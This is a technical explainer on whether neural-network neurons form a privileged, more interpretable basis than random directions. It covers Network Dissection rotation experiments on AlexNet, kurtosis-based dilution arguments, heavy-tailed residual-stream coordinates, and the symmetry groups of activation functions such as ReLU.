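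Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels in the images with object labels. Lamps cover 10,000 pixels, and 1,000 of these are also in the mask. The union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 1,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/14,000 ≈ 0.071. The mask shares more pixels with beds (1,500), but beds cover 40,000 pixels, so the IoU for "bed" is only 1,500/43,500 ≈ 0.034. "Lamp" is therefore the better match.

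A unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. An invented layer of four units illustrates how Bau and colleagues calculate a number for a layer from these scores.

| Unit | Best concept | IoU | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | 0.071 | yes |
| 2 | lamp | 0.052 | yes |
| 3 | bed | 0.034 | no |
| 4 | sky | 0.120 | yes |

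Three units are detectors, but two of them detect lamps, so the layer has two unique detectors. Bau and colleagues measure the layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors.

The method still looks only at the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations, but that is far more than a person sees when reading top examples. Broden has about 60,000 images and AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions per image, so 0.5% is roughly 50,000 positions per unit.

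The choice of 0.5% also affects which concepts a unit can match. The IoU between a mask and a concept cannot be higher than the smaller one's share of all pixels divided by the larger one's share. A mask that covers 0.5% of pixels can therefore reach at most 0.017 with a colour that fills 30% of them, which is below the cut-off. If the mask covered the top 4% instead, the limit would rise to 0.13, and a mask placed at random would already score about 0.037. Looser thresholds should therefore favour common colours. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found this when they varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original study. With a loose threshold, a unit sensitive to paintings and a unit sensitive to horses both matched "brown" best. A threshold tighter than 0.5% identified fewer objects.

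### Rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as kitchen and coast. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. They drew a rotation Q uniformly at random, applied it to the layer's output and ran Network Dissection on the result. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

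The result contradicts the "most directions" hypothesis for this layer, and Bau and colleagues call it consistent with the alternative, that neurons are special. The drop is also partly statistical, because a random mixture adds the activity of many other neurons to any one neuron's signal.

They also rotated the layer part of the way. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of 128 separate rotations, each through its own angle in its own plane. For α between 0 and 1, the matrix Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of its full angle, so α = 0 leaves the neurons unchanged and α = 1 gives Q. The number of unique detectors fell as α rose, so the original neurons included more unique detectors than the nearby bases on the path towards Q or the basis given by Q itself.

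Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million scene photographs, and one trained on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell significantly in both. It fell further in the Places365 network, which they say is because that network had more detectors before the rotation.

A rotation need not reduce the network's accuracy, because in principle the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can compensate for a rotation. They took the Places365 network, which had an accuracy of 50.3%, and froze everything up to the pooling step after conv5. They then reset and retrained the three layers above it, once on the original features and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The 0.2-point difference is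 small compared with the gain from retraining, so the upper layers learned the task about equally well from the rotated features, even though those match far fewer concepts.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the best single unit in conv5 with the best direction in a rotated version of the layer for each of five concepts. For most concepts, the single unit had both the higher IoU and the more convincing top images. The exception was heads, where the top images of the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the single unit's. Someone who looked only at the top images could have concluded, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, that the rotated direction was as good as the single unit.

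### Do the labels describe what people see?

The rotation result depends on whether the labels are accurate. Bau and colleagues tested the labels with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit of the Places205 AlexNet, a rater saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted and decided whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. Zhou and colleagues report that the phrases appeared in random order and raters did not know where each came from.

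The test covered only units for which raters had accepted the human description, which was true of 194 of the 256 units in conv5. Raters judged 71% of the Network Dissection labels descriptive for these units, against 91% of the human-written ones. The results differed by type of concept:

| Type of concept | Units in conv5 | Human-written labels | Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
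| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Object part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels for textures were the weakest, and those for scenes did slightly better than the human ones, although 21 units are too few to establish a five-point difference. In the first convolutional layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden's limited vocabulary of colours and textures. Some disagreements are about wording. For example, Network Dissection labels one unit in the fourth layer a "crosswalk" detector, while people described it as responding to horizontal lines.

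The labels at conv5 are imperfect but usually reasonable. However, the raters judged only the network's own neurons. Annotators found patterns in 82% of random directions in BERT, so raters might have accepted phrases for many rotated units too. That would not make the drop in IoU wrong, but the two ways of measuring interpretability would give different results for random directions in the same layer.

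### Fewer detectors under batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues saw a similar loss in an unrotated network. They added batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread within every batch of training images, to each convolutional layer of the Places205 AlexNet. Accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% without it, but interpretability seemed to fall significantly. Chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation, because three repeats of the original network from different random starting weights had about the same number of detectors as one another.

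Bau and colleagues suggest an intuition for why batch normalisation reduces the number of detectors. It removes differences in scale between units, which might make it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, with the same effect as a random rotation. They did not test this. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately without mixing channels, so any rotation would have to come from its effect on training. It may also reduce the number of detectors for some other reason.

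ResNet had the most unique detectors of the four types of network in the 2017 study and AlexNet the fewest, even though ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because ResNet is also much deeper than AlexNet and has 2,048 units in its last layer, compared with AlexNet's 256. But it shows that a layer can have many detectors despite batch normalisation.

### One rotation matrix

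Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo, two students who presented the study in a computer vision course at the University of Texas, objected that the result depended on a single rotation matrix. They wanted means and standard deviations over several rotations. They also pointed out that a 90° rotation between two axes only swaps the two units, so the number of unique detectors stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues ran ten repeats, which meets the request for more rotations. One rotation was already a fairly large sample, since its 256 rows are 256 random directions. The point about 90° is correct for a matrix that only reorders the neurons, and it shows that the size of an angle does not measure how thoroughly a rotation mixes them. But a uniformly drawn rotation spreads its weights over the whole layer and has practically no chance of being close to a reordering.

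A more serious limitation is that all of these experiments used the same layer of the same architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied Network Dissection to partial rotations of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. In ConvNeXt and inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50, the percentage of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation, which the paper calls surprising. The 80% drop is therefore well supported for AlexNet's conv5 but does not hold for image models in general. One likely reason for the difference is the activation function applied to each layer.

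### Concepts missing from the list

A unit scores badly if it detects a concept that Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the corner of a room, which is hard to name. A unit can also be too specific. One that detects the legs of wooden stools would overlap with only a small part of the pixels labelled "chair" and so have a low IoU.

These gaps lower the scores of both neurons and random directions, so they could explain the 80% drop only if Broden lacked the concepts that random directions detect more often than those that neurons detect. This is possible, because Broden's concepts correspond to single English words, while a mixture of neurons might respond to something that takes a phrase to describe.

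One remedy is to allow combinations of labels. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search that starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, joins each to every other concept with logical operators, keeps the best combinations, and repeats up to a set length. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) quotes an example from earlier work, "blue and not water". A longer list of candidates raises the best IoU for any direction, even a meaningless one, so a fair test would use the same search for neurons and rotated units. If rotated units gained much more from it than neurons, the original gap would be partly due to the vocabulary of single labels.

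Another remedy is a longer list of concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed labels with a segmentation model, a network that can mark which pixels in any image belong to each of 1,825 concepts. It also counted the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and kept the minimum IoU for a match at 4%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The new labels are less reliable than human ones, since the segmentation model has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

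### A low cut-off

An IoU of 0.04 is a modest overlap. If a unit's mask and a concept cover the same number of pixels, less than 8% of the mask overlaps the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that units supposed to represent concepts often respond to them only weakly. Even the best match among the examples on the Bau and colleagues project page, a ResNet unit that matches trains, has an IoU of only 0.293.

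Chance overlap is much lower than the cut-off, though. If a unit's mask and a concept each cover 0.5% of all pixels and are unrelated, their expected IoU is about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. Each unit's label is the best match from more than a thousand scores, which makes lucky matches more likely, but this applies equally to rotated units.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that such units should not be called detectors. In each of three networks, they took the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" and recorded its responses to ImageNet photographs. Buses activated these units more than other images did on average, but the activations overlapped heavily. They also measured precision, a common metric defined as the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. At least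 one of the three units had a precision of zero for buses, and none reached 0.75, the level that an earlier study had required of an object detector.

A unit can look good or bad depending on the measure. Bau and colleagues (2020) report a unit in VGG-16 that matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. A simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else. If the unit is equally accurate on both, and every class has the same number of images, then about 144 images of other things exceed the threshold for every 1.7 images of airplanes. Roughly 99% of the images that the unit picks out therefore do not show an airplane. Gale and colleagues report false alarm rates of this size for the most selective units in AlexNet. Such a unit carries real information about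 a rare class but would be a poor classifier of it.

These criticisms concern what a match means, and they apply equally to neurons and random directions. The cut-off matters more for the rotation experiment because it affects the size of the drop. If five detectors had IoUs of 0.045, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.15, and a rotation lowered every score by 30%, only the last two would stay above 0.04, and the number of detectors would fall by 60%. The 80% drop in AlexNet therefore does not mean that rotated units are 80% less interpretable. Bau and colleagues say that the ranking of networks stays the same at other cut-offs, so more neurons than rotated units would probably still count as detectors, but the drop need not be 80%.

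Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid the cut-off by adding up the number of detectors over all possible cut-offs ξ from 0 to 1:

S₁ = ∫₀¹ (number of units with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ.

A unit counts at every cut-off up to its own IoU, so it contributes its IoU to the total, and S₁ is the sum of all the units' IoUs. Their second measure, S₂, counts only the best unit for each concept. For the four-unit layer above, S₁ = 0.071 + 0.052 + 0.034 + 0.120 = 0.277, and S₂ = 0.225 because it leaves out the weaker lamp unit. A unit that falls from 0.045 to 0.035 now lowers S₁ by 0.01 instead of disappearing from the count. They also choose each unit's label on one part of Broden and compute its score on another, so a lucky match on the first part does not inflate the result.

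Doumanoglou and colleagues used these measures to compare the neurons of several image models with a rotation learned without concept labels. The learning algorithm looks for perpendicular directions such that only a few are strongly active at each position of an image. The learned rotation scored higher than the neurons. For random rotations, they rely on the result of Bau and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that neurons are more interpretable than random directions but less interpretable than the best available ones. De Varda and colleagues found the same order in language models, using other measures.

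*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) compares the IoU with another score, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. The two scores are correlated but can lead to different labels. For one unit of a ResNet trained on Places365, chosen as an illustration, the concepts with the highest AUC included "throne room" and "fur", and their images looked much alike. Images of the concepts with the highest IoU, such as "nursery" and "attic", looked less alike. A random rotation could affect the two scores differently, so repeating the experiment with the AUC would be a useful check.

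### Unique detectors, total detectors and shared concepts

Zhou and colleagues prefer the number of unique detectors because it reflects how many different concepts a layer covers. They concede that this measure favours large networks. That bias does not affect the rotation experiment, where the layer has 256 units before and after, but counting only unique concepts can still distort the comparison. A rotation could destroy nine of a layer's ten lamp detectors without changing the number of unique detectors. It could also leave most units above the cut-off but matching the same few common concepts, so that the number of unique detectors falls sharply while the total barely changes. In that case, an 80% drop in unique detectors would overstate how many readable units were lost.

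The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues found repeated matches in VGG-16, where several units matched "airplane" and several matched "head". Reporting both totals would resolve the ambiguity for a given layer, and S₁ and S₂ provide both without a cut-off. The 2022 paper that found a rising percentage of interpretable units in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt counted every unit above the cut-off, so its numbers and the 80% drop measure slightly different things.

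Neither total includes concepts that several neurons represent together. Zhou and colleagues list this among the method's biases, and Crosley and Goo looked for such cases. They standardised each unit's activations, selected those for a single concept, and computed the direction along which these varied most. If one neuron represents the concept, that direction should lie close to the neuron's axis. Unit 502 stood out for birds, but no unit did for trains, where combinations of several units seemed easier to interpret. Crosley and Goo called their evidence mixed, and two concepts in a class presentation are a very small sample. The results still illustrate a limit of the count, because Network Dissection would include the bird unit but not a train direction spread over many neurons of the original layer, even if the network represents trains equally well.

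## What mixing many neurons does to a concept signal

Simple arithmetic predicts much of how a random rotation should affect a layer. If each concept has its own, rarely active neuron, a random direction obscures the concept's signal with the activity of all the other neurons. If concepts lie along directions unrelated to the neurons, a rotation only replaces one mixture with another, and nothing should change. Comparing these predictions with the effect of a rotation tests whether neurons are special, without labelled images or human readers.

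### How much of one neuron is left in a random direction

Take a layer of d neurons whose activations a₁, …, a_d are independent of one another and have the same variance σ². The activation of a direction v is z = v₁a₁ + … + v_d a_d. It also has variance σ², because the squares of the weights add up to 1. Neuron i is independent of all the others, so its covariance with z comes from a single term, v_i σ². Its correlation with z is therefore

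corr(z, a_i) = v_i σ² / (σ × σ) = v_i.

In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 1/16 with any one neuron and about 0.19 with the neuron it resembles most. Even that neuron accounts for less than 4% of the direction's variance, since 0.19² ≈ 0.036.

Suppose one neuron is on for photographs of lamps, which make up 1% of the images, and off for the rest. Its two values are then about 10 standard deviations apart. In a random direction, the average gap between lamp photographs and others is multiplied by the neuron's weight v_i, which reduces it to about 0.6 standard deviations for a typical weight and 1.9 for the largest. The rest of the variation comes from the other 255 neurons, so in most directions many photographs without lamps score higher than photographs with them.

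### Heavy tails and dilution

A rarely active neuron has a heavy-tailed distribution, with most values near its average and a few far from it. The usual measure is excess kurtosis. For a variable a with mean μ,

excess kurtosis = E[(a − μ)⁴] / (E[(a − μ)²])² − 3,

where E denotes the average over inputs. The fourth power gives rare extreme values a large influence, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution. For a neuron that is on for a share p of inputs and otherwise off, the formula simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. A neuron that is on 1% of the time has an excess kurtosis of 95, and one that is on 10% of the time has only about 5.

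To see what mixing does, let every neuron have mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis k, so that E[a_i⁴] = k + 3. When we expand z⁴, independence removes every term in which some neuron appears an odd number of times. This leaves

E[z⁴] = (k + 3) Σ v_i⁴ + 3 Σ_{i≠j} v_i² v_j².

The second sum equals 1 − Σ v_i⁴, again because the squared weights add up to 1. The expression simplifies to 3 + k Σ v_i⁴, so z has an excess kurtosis of k Σ v_i⁴. For a single neuron the sum is 1, and nothing is lost. For the direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) in the three-neuron layer used earlier, the sum is 33/81, so 41% of the kurtosis remains. For a random direction, v_i⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)), and adding up d such terms gives

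average excess kurtosis of a random direction = 3k/(d + 2).

The table shows what happens to neurons with k = 100 as layers get wider.

| Neurons in the layer | Typical weight | Largest weight, usually about | Excess kurtosis left from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 1,280 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a layer's mixing matrix. They describe it as a version of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities approach a normal distribution. Engineers already use this effect to help store activations in low-precision numbers, which is hard when some values are extreme. Ji and colleagues cite QuaRot, a method that rotates a trained language model's hidden states to remove the extremes without changing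 what the full-precision model computes.

The smallest mixture is the sum of two neurons, which gives each a weight of about 0.71 and halves the kurtosis. Klindt and colleagues added every pair of neurons in an early layer of an image model and compared the interpretability index of the sum with that of the better neuron. Most sums scored lower, and the more interpretable a neuron was, the less it could gain from any partner. Both findings fit the dilution argument. However, a good fraction of the sums scored higher than either neuron. Some of these gains may be luck, because the index depends on only five images, but some could come from concepts that two neurons share, which dilution would not explain.

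### When a rotation should change nothing

Suppose instead that the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. Let the activation vector be c₁w₁ + … + c_d w_d, where c_j is the strength of concept j and the w_j are perpendicular unit vectors with a random orientation. Each neuron is then a random mixture of all the concepts, with an excess kurtosis of about 3k/(d + 2). A rotation Q changes the coordinates but not their statistics, because it replaces the w_j with the vectors Qw_j, which are also perpendicular and randomly oriented.

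With 256 neurons, average kurtosis should therefore be 258/3 = 86 times lower for random directions than for neurons if each concept has its own neuron, and the same for both if concepts and neurons are unrelated. If each concept is spread evenly over 16 neurons, and each neuron combines 16 concepts, a neuron's kurtosis is a sixteenth of the concepts' kurtosis k. For k = 100, that is about 6, still five times the value for random directions.

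Mixing dilutes a signal only if the original coordinates were purer than random mixtures, so the 80% drop in AlexNet after rotation is evidence that they were. This also answers the objection that the drop was automatic because mixing would reduce the scores of any coordinates.

### Real layers break the assumptions

Neurons in a trained layer are not independent. Suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The correlation between z and neuron i then becomes

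(0.9 v_i + 0.1 s) / √(0.9 + 0.1 s²),

where s is the sum of the direction's weights and is typically about 1 in size. With v_i = 1/16 and s = 1, the result is 0.16 instead of 0.06. Random directions keep whatever many neurons have in common, so they can look more meaningful than the formula predicts. Neurons also differ in variance, and a few with very large variance can dominate every mixture.

Concepts can also outnumber neurons. If 2,560 concepts lie along random directions in a 256-neuron layer, each neuron mixes all of them. If each concept has an excess kurtosis of 100, each neuron has an excess kurtosis of roughly 300/2,560 ≈ 0.12. Rotating the layer leaves this value about the same, even though each concept still has a direction.

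The formula is therefore a guide, and a real test has to compare measured values. A researcher records a layer's activations and computes the kurtosis of their coordinates, then applies a random rotation to the same activations and computes the kurtosis again. If the kurtosis is higher before the rotation, the layer's axes differ from random ones.

k can be the same before and after the rotation even if every neuron encodes its own concept. For example, k is zero in both cases if the concept strengths are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Such variables have the same joint distribution in every rotated basis, so no statistic computed from the activations alone could distinguish the neurons from rotated directions.

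### Heavy tails in the residual stream

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used a version of this test when they found extreme coordinates in a language model's residual stream. Tim Dettmers had already found that a few coordinates of large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and her colleagues ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through their model and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. The count grew from earlier to later layers.

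A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they turned to kurtosis. They treated the 1,280 coordinates of one token's vector as samples from a distribution, computed the kurtosis without subtracting 3, and averaged over many tokens. The derivation above instead uses the kurtosis of one neuron across many inputs. They expected a value of 3 if the axes were not special, because a feature that points in a random direction contributes normally distributed amounts to the coordinates, and a sum of such contributions is also normal.

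A single coordinate can push the kurtosis far above 3, as one did in this model. For example, if 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one more has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

The fall in kurtosis to almost 3 after a random rotation would happen in any model. The rotation gives any vector a uniformly random direction, and the expected kurtosis of its coordinates is then 3d/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions. For 1,280 dimensions, that is 2.995. The rotated value therefore confirms that the measure works, and the evidence about the model comes from the unrotated value.

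### Where the special axes come from

LayerNorm, the standard normalisation step, subtracts the coordinates' mean and rescales each coordinate separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with their own replacement, which treats all directions alike, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

They then trained two models with random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same fixed rotation when it reads from the residual stream and the inverse when it writes to it, so all layers compute in the same basis but the stream uses a different one. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a basis.

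Both models performed essentially as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the shared model, the heavy tails reappeared in the basis where the layers compute. In the independent model, only small tails remained there, mostly in early layers. Heavy tails therefore seem to depend on many layers computing in the same basis, and the model can perform well without them.

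These results led them to suspect Adam's separate rescaling of each weight's update. Ji and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. A gradient of length 1 along one axis, (1, 0), gives the step (1, 0). A gradient of the same length along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), gives the step (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Plain gradient descent would take equally long steps in both cases, so training with it has no preferred axes.

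*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* tested a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which needed about 16 times as many training steps to reach the same loss. The post calls this result conclusive, which is fair for that model but a strong claim about much larger ones.

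Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, probably also matter. Ji and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this addition stops the dilution, because each coordinate of the input is carried over to the same coordinate of the output. In their experiments, the excess kurtosis of transformers trained with a variant of Adam kept growing during training. An optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices slowed the growth, but the kurtosis was still high. It stayed near 0 (0.259 in layer 16) only when they also removed the residual connections and started from orthogonal weights. These experiments did not compare a layer with its rotation, and when the values of many tokens are pooled, a few tokens with very long vectors can raise the kurtosis in any basis.

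### Comparing axes between models

Kurtosis shows that some axes are unusual, but not whether training produces the same axes each time. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect that it would not. It proves, for an idealised class of networks with residual streams, that two networks can match exactly up to a change of basis while no coordinate of one corresponds to any coordinate of the other. If the coordinates of separately trained models do agree, something other than the function the models compute must be the cause.

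De Varda and colleagues found slight agreement between the models' axes, since rotation lowered the correlation between matched axes from 0.27 to 0.25 (95% interval for the drop, 0.016 to 0.027). Under the dilution formula, the correlation would fall from 1 to about 0.12 if two models had identical axes and 768 independent neurons. The much smaller observed drop suggests that most of what the models share is not aligned with their axes, and that correlated coordinates let almost any direction match reasonably well.

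They also followed five sizes of the Pythia language model through training, comparing pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. The gap between original and rotated axes was 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end, so the small agreement is mostly learned. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) appears to contradict this. It compares models trained from different seeds, including Pythia-70m and a small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, and concludes that their bases differ by a uniformly random rotation R. One piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For a random rotation in d dimensions, this distance should be about √(2d), or 11.31 for d =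 64. The paper measured 10.80 to 11.25 in the small model.

But the squared distance equals 2d − 2 tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A matrix that reorders the neurons, leaving none in place, has only zeros on its diagonal, so it also gives exactly 11.31. The distance therefore cannot distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the same axes, while de Varda and colleagues' matching ignores order. Even if the bases were almost random, an agreement as small as 0.014 would be hard to see in a measure of the whole rotation.

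Other recent measures look for alignment in different places:

- *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses soft matching, which for two layers of equal size finds the best one-to-one pairing of their neurons. De Varda and colleagues let several neurons of one model share a partner in the other. The 2025 paper notes that two models may also store the same features in different arrangements, in which case a neuron-by-neuron score would understate how much they have in common.
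- *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (2025) applies the rotation test to derivatives. It takes the matrix of derivatives of a small network's neurons with respect to its inputs, computes the determinants of its k × k blocks, and checks whether a random rotation makes their distribution less heavy-tailed. For single derivatives (k = 1), the ratio was near 1 for every network. For larger blocks, it was noticeably higher in a network that had learned the XOR function than in networks trained on linear or random targets.
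- *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests whether activations cluster around the directions that the architecture singles out, which need not be the neurons.

### Heavy tails are not meanings

A coordinate can be extreme without carrying information about the input. For example, if one coordinate of the residual stream equals 20 for every token, the kurtosis across coordinates is very high for every token. Entire activation vectors can also be extreme. In most of the models De Varda and colleagues studied, the first token of each sentence, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than the others. They excluded these tokens because the long vectors inflated the results.

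A rarely active neuron can also respond to unrelated things. Suppose one neuron is on for cats, which appear in 0.5% of images, and for cars, which appear in another 0.5%. It is on for 1% of images and has an excess kurtosis of 95, the same as a neuron that detects lamps in 1% of images. Kurtosis measures how rare and extreme the activity is, but not what the active inputs have in common.

Conversely, a meaningful neuron may have no heavy tail. If half the sentences in a collection are in the past tense, a neuron that is on for exactly those sentences has an excess kurtosis of −2. Randomly rotating the activations would bring this closer to 0, so a researcher looking only for heavy tails would conclude that the neuron was less special than the mixtures containing it.

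Klindt and colleagues report some evidence of a link between rare activity and meaning. In their image model, neurons and clustered directions whose top images lay close together on a map of image similarity tended to have a higher interpretability index. But they built the map from the same perceptual measure that defines the index, so some agreement was inevitable.

De Varda and colleagues came closer to testing meaning by training a linear predictor of known properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, on the coordinates of the residual stream. They first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance so that outliers would not dominate because of their size. Then they measured the kurtosis of the predictor's weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis was higher for the original axes than for random rotations in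 all 12 models, for both yes-or-no and graded properties. The original axes therefore concentrate information about properties that people can name, but the result does not show that any single coordinate represents only one property.

A direction can also be privileged without being a coordinate axis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes that a language model's prediction defines such a direction in the residual stream. That direction depends on the text, so comparing fixed coordinates with their rotations would not reveal it.

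## How the activation function changes the result

Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's conv5 activations just after the ReLU, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, the drop depends on that ReLU, and neurons in a layer without one should be no more interpretable than random directions. The paper supports this with a short proof about the ReLU and with rotation experiments on three image models. The proof is correct, but the experimental results have more than one possible explanation.

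### The changes of basis that a ReLU allows

Suppose we multiply a layer's values by an invertible matrix A just before the activation function σ. If some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, the next layer can undo the change by multiplying by B⁻¹. The network then computes the same function, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to the other. The paper calls the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ.

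In a linear layer, σ leaves x as it is, so every invertible matrix qualifies, with B = A. A ReLU is much stricter, as a few test inputs show:

1. If all entries of x are negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so Bσ(x) is zero and σ(Ax) must be zero too. This holds for every such x only if A has no negative entries.
2. If neuron i has the value 1 and all others are 0, the ReLU changes nothing on either side, so column i of B equals column i of A. Hence B = A.
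3. If neuron i has the value 1 and neuron j has the value −t, the ReLU deletes the −t, and Bσ(x) is column i of A. Row k of σ(Ax), however, is max(0, A_ki − tA_kj), which is smaller than A_ki if both entries are positive. No row of A can therefore have two positive entries.

An invertible matrix that passes these tests has exactly one positive entry in each row and column. It reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number, but it never mixes them. The paper works out the same group for other activation functions:

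| Activation function | Changes of basis that it allows |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, with positive rescaling |
| Leaky ReLU (negative inputs multiplied by a fixed slope other than 1) | Reordering, with positive rescaling |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reordering only |
| Gaussian, proportional to e^(−x²/2) | Reordering, with changes of sign |
| Power, x^d with d of at least 2 | Reordering, with any non-zero rescaling |

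The paper also proves a converse for the ReLU. If every matrix in the group maps a finite set of rays onto itself, all the rays lie along neuron axes. The neuron directions can therefore be identified from the ReLU's symmetries alone. This makes the neuron basis privileged in the sense of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, but it does not make any neuron meaningful.

The group also does not measure how strongly an activation function favours the neurons. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.99 is almost linear, yet it allows exactly the same matrices as an ordinary ReLU. The calculation leaves out the effects of training. For example, the paper notes that weight decay, which keeps weights small, makes some rescalings preferable to others.

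Batch normalisation before the ReLU adds only further rescalings of single channels to these symmetries, so the architecture's symmetries do not explain why it would make networks rotate their axes, as Bau and colleagues suggested it does.

### Testing the symmetries on trained networks

The researchers tested the theory on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed the values before a ReLU, either by randomly reordering and rescaling the channels or by applying a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. Over ten trials, the rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than the reordering and rescaling did.

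AlexNet lost almost no accuracy when Zhou and colleagues rotated its conv5 activations, but they applied the rotation after the ReLU, where it loses no information.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether networks trained from different random starting weights end up with the same neurons. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter, a technique called stitching. An adapter that could apply any linear map to the channels, plus a constant shift, nearly matched the original networks' accuracy of 91.3%. An adapter that could only reorder and rescale channels lost less than 10 points at every ReLU layer but one. Besides the ordering, this restricted adapter has only one adjustable number per channel, but it did better than low-rank linear adapters with more.

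Separately trained ReLU networks therefore have much in common neuron by neuron, though a clear gap remains between the two adapters. The gap could mean that some concepts are spread over several neurons, and spread differently in each network. In ResNet20, a deeper but much smaller network, the researchers replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU and varied its slope. The restricted adapter lost a similar amount of accuracy at every slope they tried below 1, as the symmetry group predicts.

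### Inputs that leave one neuron active

The symmetry argument explains why neurons differ from other directions, but not why neurons should be more meaningful. Klindt and colleagues give an argument for why they should be. The signs of K neurons before a ReLU divide activation space into 2^K regions. In a region where m neurons are positive, the ReLU keeps those m values and sets the rest to zero.

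With three neurons, one region has no active neurons, three have one, three have two, and one has all three. In general, the number of regions with m active neurons is the number of ways to choose m of the K neurons. Klindt and colleagues instead give K − 1 regions for two active neurons, which is inconsistent with their own three-neuron diagram, but their argument does not depend on this count.

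In a layer of two neurons, two inputs might have the values (3, −1) and (1, −4) before the ReLU. Afterwards they are (3, 0) and (1, 0), so the next layer can tell them apart only by the value of neuron 1. If many inputs make neuron 1 positive and neuron 2 negative, the next layer depends on neuron 1 alone to distinguish all of them. Klindt and colleagues hypothesise that neurons which are active while the others are inactive are more interpretable, and that these neurons form the privileged basis.

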